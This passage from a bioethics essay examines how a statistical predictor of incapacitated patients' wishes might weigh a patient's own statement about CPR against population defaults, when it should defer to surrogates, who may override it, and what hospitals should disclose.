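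A high *k* makes the proxy more careful, but it also moves the burden of proof from people who want CPR to people who don't. If wrongly withholding CPR counts as 19 times as bad as wrongly giving it, the proxy would override a refusal that is 80% reliable, even when 80% of similar people also want to refuse. A designer who chooses a high *k* to protect life could therefore override many of the people the proxy serves.

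This is a good reason to let patients influence *k*. Washington University (2022) describes a similar idea for AI in medical screening. Researchers asked patients whether they would want AI alone to make diagnoses, want nothing to do with it, or prefer a "decision threshold" reflecting how much risk they would accept. An interviewer could ask an equivalent question about CPR: "If doctors can't be sure what you would want, which mistake would you rather they risked?" Even a rough answer shows whether *k* is above or below one.

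### A heavier burden for unusual people

Suppose the woman's neighbour, who is the same age, spoke to the same interviewer on the same day and refused CPR. If both have strokes, and both mistakes are equally bad, the neighbour will get what she asked for even if the hospital has lost her answer, but the woman will only if her answer is more than 80% reliable. Under this rule, people with unusual values need better evidence of their wishes than people with typical ones.

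Defenders of the rule can reply that it trusts both women equally, since it uses the same *q* for each. The difference arises because the mistaken requests come from a large group and the genuine ones from a small group. Ignoring this leads to more wrong decisions. At a *q* of 75%, the rule gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right, while following everybody's statement gets 750 right.

The rule makes 50 more correct decisions than following statements does, but it is wrong for everyone who wants CPR. That includes the 150 people who told the interviewer they wanted it, whose answers made no difference. The rule is right for everyone who doesn't want CPR, while following statements is right for 75% of each group. A hospital could reasonably accept 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients to avoid ignoring everyone who asks for CPR.

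The conflict disappears when records are good. When *q* is 90%, following statements gets 900 decisions right, and the rule leads to the same treatments. So the best remedy is to improve weak records while people can still answer, above all by asking again when an answer is unusual. This still burdens people with unusual values more, but a short conversation is a much smaller burden than having a request overridden.

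The rule also treats a statement only as evidence, whereas Funer and Hempeler regard a directive as both evidence and a choice. A bank that receives an unusual payment order may phone the customer to check that she meant it. Once she confirms, the bank can't refuse the payment on the grounds that most customers spend their money differently. Population figures can likewise justify a second conversation with a patient, but they are a poor reason to overrule a decision she made clearly and knowingly.

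### Simpler rules

A hospital could avoid the arithmetic by having the proxy always follow a clear statement, without consulting the population default. A statement would count as clear only if the patient had capacity when she made it, understood the likely results, meant it as an instruction and described something close to her present condition. This rule respects the patient's statement as a decision, and staff can apply it without estimating *q*.

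Its weakness is that somebody has to judge what counts as clear. A doctor who thinks a request is unwise may find ambiguities in it that she would overlook in a request she agreed with. Hospitals could reduce this bias by having a reviewer judge the record with the patient's choice hidden. The reviewer would still see what the interviewer asked and what the patient knew.

A stricter rule would use the default only when there is no record of the person's wishes. It protects people who never wrote their wishes in a formal document, and outsiders can easily check whether a hospital has followed it. But it gives a joke at a party the same weight as a signed directive, so one vague remark about fighting to the end would outweigh the preferences of 95% of similar people.

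The odds rule is most useful between these extremes, for statements that are informative but fall short of a decision. The woman's remark is probably one of these. She described the right kind of condition, but she said it only once, and nobody knows whether she meant it as an instruction.

### Leaving the decision to a human

A proxy can also decline to make a recommendation when it is too uncertain. How uncertain it must be depends on who would decide instead. If the surrogate would be right 68% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, the proxy should leave the decision to the surrogate whenever its own chance of error is above 32%. At a 43% chance that the woman wants CPR, a recommendation to withhold it has a 43% chance of being wrong, so the proxy should abstain. At 69%, a recommendation to give CPR has a 31% chance of being wrong, which is just low enough for the proxy to make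 it. Surrogates are probably less accurate in the hardest cases, so the proxy should abstain over a narrower range than these figures imply.

Abstaining also wastes information. The surrogate's opinion can go into the same calculation. An opinion that is right 68% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.1. If the woman's daughter thinks her mother would want CPR, the probability rises from 43% to 61%, and if she thinks the opposite, it falls to 26%. This works only if the daughter's opinion is independent, so staff should ask for it before showing her the proxy's figures. Her opinion adds little if she is only recalling the same remark from five years ago.

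Most of the cases that go to a human will involve people with unusual wishes. If the neighbour's refusal is also 75% reliable, the chance that she wants CPR is under 8%, so the proxy has no reason to abstain. Patients with unusual wishes therefore get more human attention, but they also depend more on relatives who may lean towards what they would want themselves.

Abstaining also favors one course of action in an emergency. If a patient's heart stops while the proxy has no recommendation, staff will start CPR under the usual clinical norm. A hospital has to decide in advance what staff will do while people are still deliberating, and tell families what it has decided.

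### Trying treatment for a limited time

Doctors can sometimes start a treatment, set a date to review it and stop if it isn't helping. Suppose a week on a ventilator that the woman didn't want would be a quarter as bad as wrongly denying her the ventilator. If the doctors make the right decision at the end of the week, the trial is better than withholding treatment whenever the chance that she wants it is above 20%. Here the chance is 43%, so they should try it.

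That assumption about the end of the week is optimistic. A trial is most useful when doctors expect to learn something from it, perhaps because the prognosis will become clearer or the patient may wake up. If they expect to learn nothing new in a week, the trial only postpones the decision. Families may also find it harder to stop a treatment than never to start it, so staff should agree with them beforehand on what would justify stopping.

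Doctors can't try CPR for a week, but they can restart the woman's heart and then treat the intensive care that follows as the trial. This option makes wrongly giving CPR less serious, and so raises *k*. It doesn't help someone who refused CPR because she wanted to die when her heart stopped.

### Where a default fits in Germany, Wales and the United States

The weight given to a population figure also depends on the order in which people must consult the evidence. According to TUM, Germany uses the order that ethicists commonly accept: a living will first, then the patient's presumed wishes, then her best interests.

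Funer and Hempeler place both the P3 and the P4 at the step concerned with presumed wishes. A prediction would then rank below a living will but above a judgment about what is best for the patient. That is a surprisingly high rank for survey data, which contain nothing about the patient's own values, past choices or remarks.

Wishes and interests were less separate in the focus groups described in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*. Participants broadly agreed that the ordinary standards of consent should apply to healthcare AI, including for patients without capacity. Their views fitted standard best-interests decision-making, in which the decision-maker needs to know the patient's wishes. One participant would weigh those wishes against the benefit of using AI, refusing it on a relative's behalf if it only sped things up but reluctantly accepting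 it if no human could do the job.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, by Howard and colleagues, reports that American surrogates first follow the patient's expressed preferences. If those are unknown and it is also unclear which option is best for the patient, surrogates consider what the patient would have chosen. A prediction of that choice would therefore matter mainly when the best medical option isn't obvious.

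A population default fits best in a best-interests judgment. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using preference prediction to improve such judgments, partly in response to the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. The preferences of most people in a given condition are reasonable evidence of what is good for someone in that condition, and nobody has to present them as the patient's own will. However, the default loses some authority when used this way, because it becomes one consideration among several.

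### What patients, surrogates and doctors want

Most patients seem to welcome a predictor as long as it makes decisions more accurate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports a survey in which 1,169 people imagined losing capacity in a car accident; 79% wanted a predictor involved and 15% did not. Supporters hoped to get the treatment they wanted, to spare their families, or both. But if the predictor and the surrogate disagreed, patients preferred to rely on the surrogate.

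Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 10 supported predictors strongly, 11 moderately and 5 not at all. One called the prediction a road map, better than starting with a blank sheet of paper. Another found it reassuring that other people had contributed to it, because she would feel less alone. Yet 24 of the 26 thought that the surrogate should decide whether to use the prediction. The sample was small and clinicians had referred the participants, so the proportions are weak evidence about surrogates in general.

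German doctors were more hesitant. Benzinger and colleagues asked 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists about a program that predicts patients' preferences when there is no valid directive and their wishes are largely unknown, which is the least controversial use of such a predictor. The doctors didn't reject it, but more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace how it reached its conclusion. Asked to describe opportunities and risks in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity, while 146 feared dehumanisation and 55 feared that doctors would rely on it too much. One worried that statistical programs would depict only the peak of the bell curve and so miss unusual patients.

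The 2026 polls asked about AI in health care generally, not about predictors for people who have lost capacity. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, as long as a human oversaw it.

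These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern AI with different amounts of power. People mostly accept a system that informs a decision but reject one that makes it. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, members of patient and family advisory councils rated letting AI make treatment decisions on its own at an average of only 1.38 out of 5, although they agreed that AI has a role in health care. The sample was about 20 people, nearly all white and most with degrees. In a larger survey in the German city of Aachen, *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 54.5% favoured using AI in treatment decisions, but only 17.3% favoured using it to select which patients to treat. A hospital that uses the same system to predict patients' wishes and to allocate scarce ventilators could lose support for both uses.

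Accuracy also matters to people more than such polls may suggest. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an experiment in which 3,000 American adults chose between hypothetical medical visits involving AI. The AI's accuracy influenced their choices more than any other feature.

### Who may override the proxy

The patient should have the first say. While she has capacity, she can forbid the use of population data, ask for a prediction, or leave the decisions to her daughter. Howard and colleagues suggest that directives could record these choices about the process, and that a patient whose surrogate won't accept them should consider appointing someone else.

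If she left no such instructions, a human should be able to reject the recommendation. Some ethicists disagree, and Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to let an algorithm decide, ahead of family members, when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. Accuracy alone doesn't justify this, because even an accurate system may use an outdated record, and a relative may know that the patient changed her mind last month. Earp and colleagues want families and clinicians to remain responsible for the decision.

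Humans don't override people's wishes impartially. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* describes an experiment in which 1,466 respondents were more likely to favour overriding a request for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and a preference for comfort care if the patient did not. An unrestricted right to override the proxy would let such attitudes influence patients' care. Anyone who overrides it should therefore have to give a reason that concerns the patient, such as a newer statement or a misread diagnosis, and not just that they wouldn't want to live like that themselves.

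Wrongly withholding treatment is harder to undo than wrongly giving it, so the safeguards needn't be the same for both. One doctor or relative could be enough to override a recommendation to withhold treatment while people look for more evidence, whereas overriding a recommendation to treat could require a surrogate and a doctor to agree. A patient's clear refusal needs protection from this rule, because otherwise a single relative could always keep her alive against her will.

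Requiring a person to approve a prediction is a weak safeguard if people feel unable to reject it. One reviewer of Earp and colleagues' paper feared that even an optional P4 would pressure surrogates, especially if staff became distressed when a family departed from the prediction. Earp and colleagues would start with small, controlled trials and ask people whether they felt pressured to defer. Researchers could also give people hypothetical cases that include some deliberately wrong predictions and count how often they catch the errors.

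### What the proxy should disclose

The odds rule has one advantage over a large model that returns a single answer, which is that a doctor can check it by hand. For the woman with the stroke, using the assumed numbers, the proxy could show this:

| Information | What the family and doctors would see |
|---|---|
| Her own statement | Her exact words asking for CPR, said once, five years ago |
| People like her | 20% want CPR, with the survey and the group it covered |
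| Reliability of her statement | Between 75% and 90%, and the reasons for that range |
| Combined estimate | A 43% to 69% chance that she wants CPR |
| Recommendation | CPR, if wrongly withholding it is more than a third worse than wrongly giving it |

Her own words should come first. If the family saw only "43%", they might never learn that she had asked for CPR. The range matters too, because the recommendation changes within it if the two possible errors are equally bad, and a single figure would hide that.

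Some surrogates may not want to see the population figures. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Confidence about the patient's wishes seems to protect them, and a contradictory prediction could undermine that confidence. Earp and colleagues would let families decline the P4's output unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. Letting them decline is reasonable for a statistic about other people, but much less so for the patient's own statement, which a surrogate has a duty to consider even if it is painful to read.

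Doctors and patients may disagree about how much to disclose. Health professionals in the Welsh focus groups thought they needn't ask for consent when AI only helped a clinician decide, and that they wouldn't necessarily cite every source anyway. But 75% of the Aachen patients wanted to know when doctors used AI in treatment decisions, and the advisory council members rated telling all patients how AI is used at an average of 4.48 out of 5. Gleeson (2026) reports in *53% of US adults feel they have no say* that just over half of Americans feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their care.

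Hospitals should tell people about the proxy when they record their wishes, because a patient who has lost capacity can't object later. They should explain which default applies if the record is unclear, how it treats unusual answers, and how to opt out. They should also publish their values of *s* and *k* and announce any changes. Howard and colleagues suggest an independent board to oversee predictors. Such a board could check whether a hospital had changed *k* when its intensive care beds were full.
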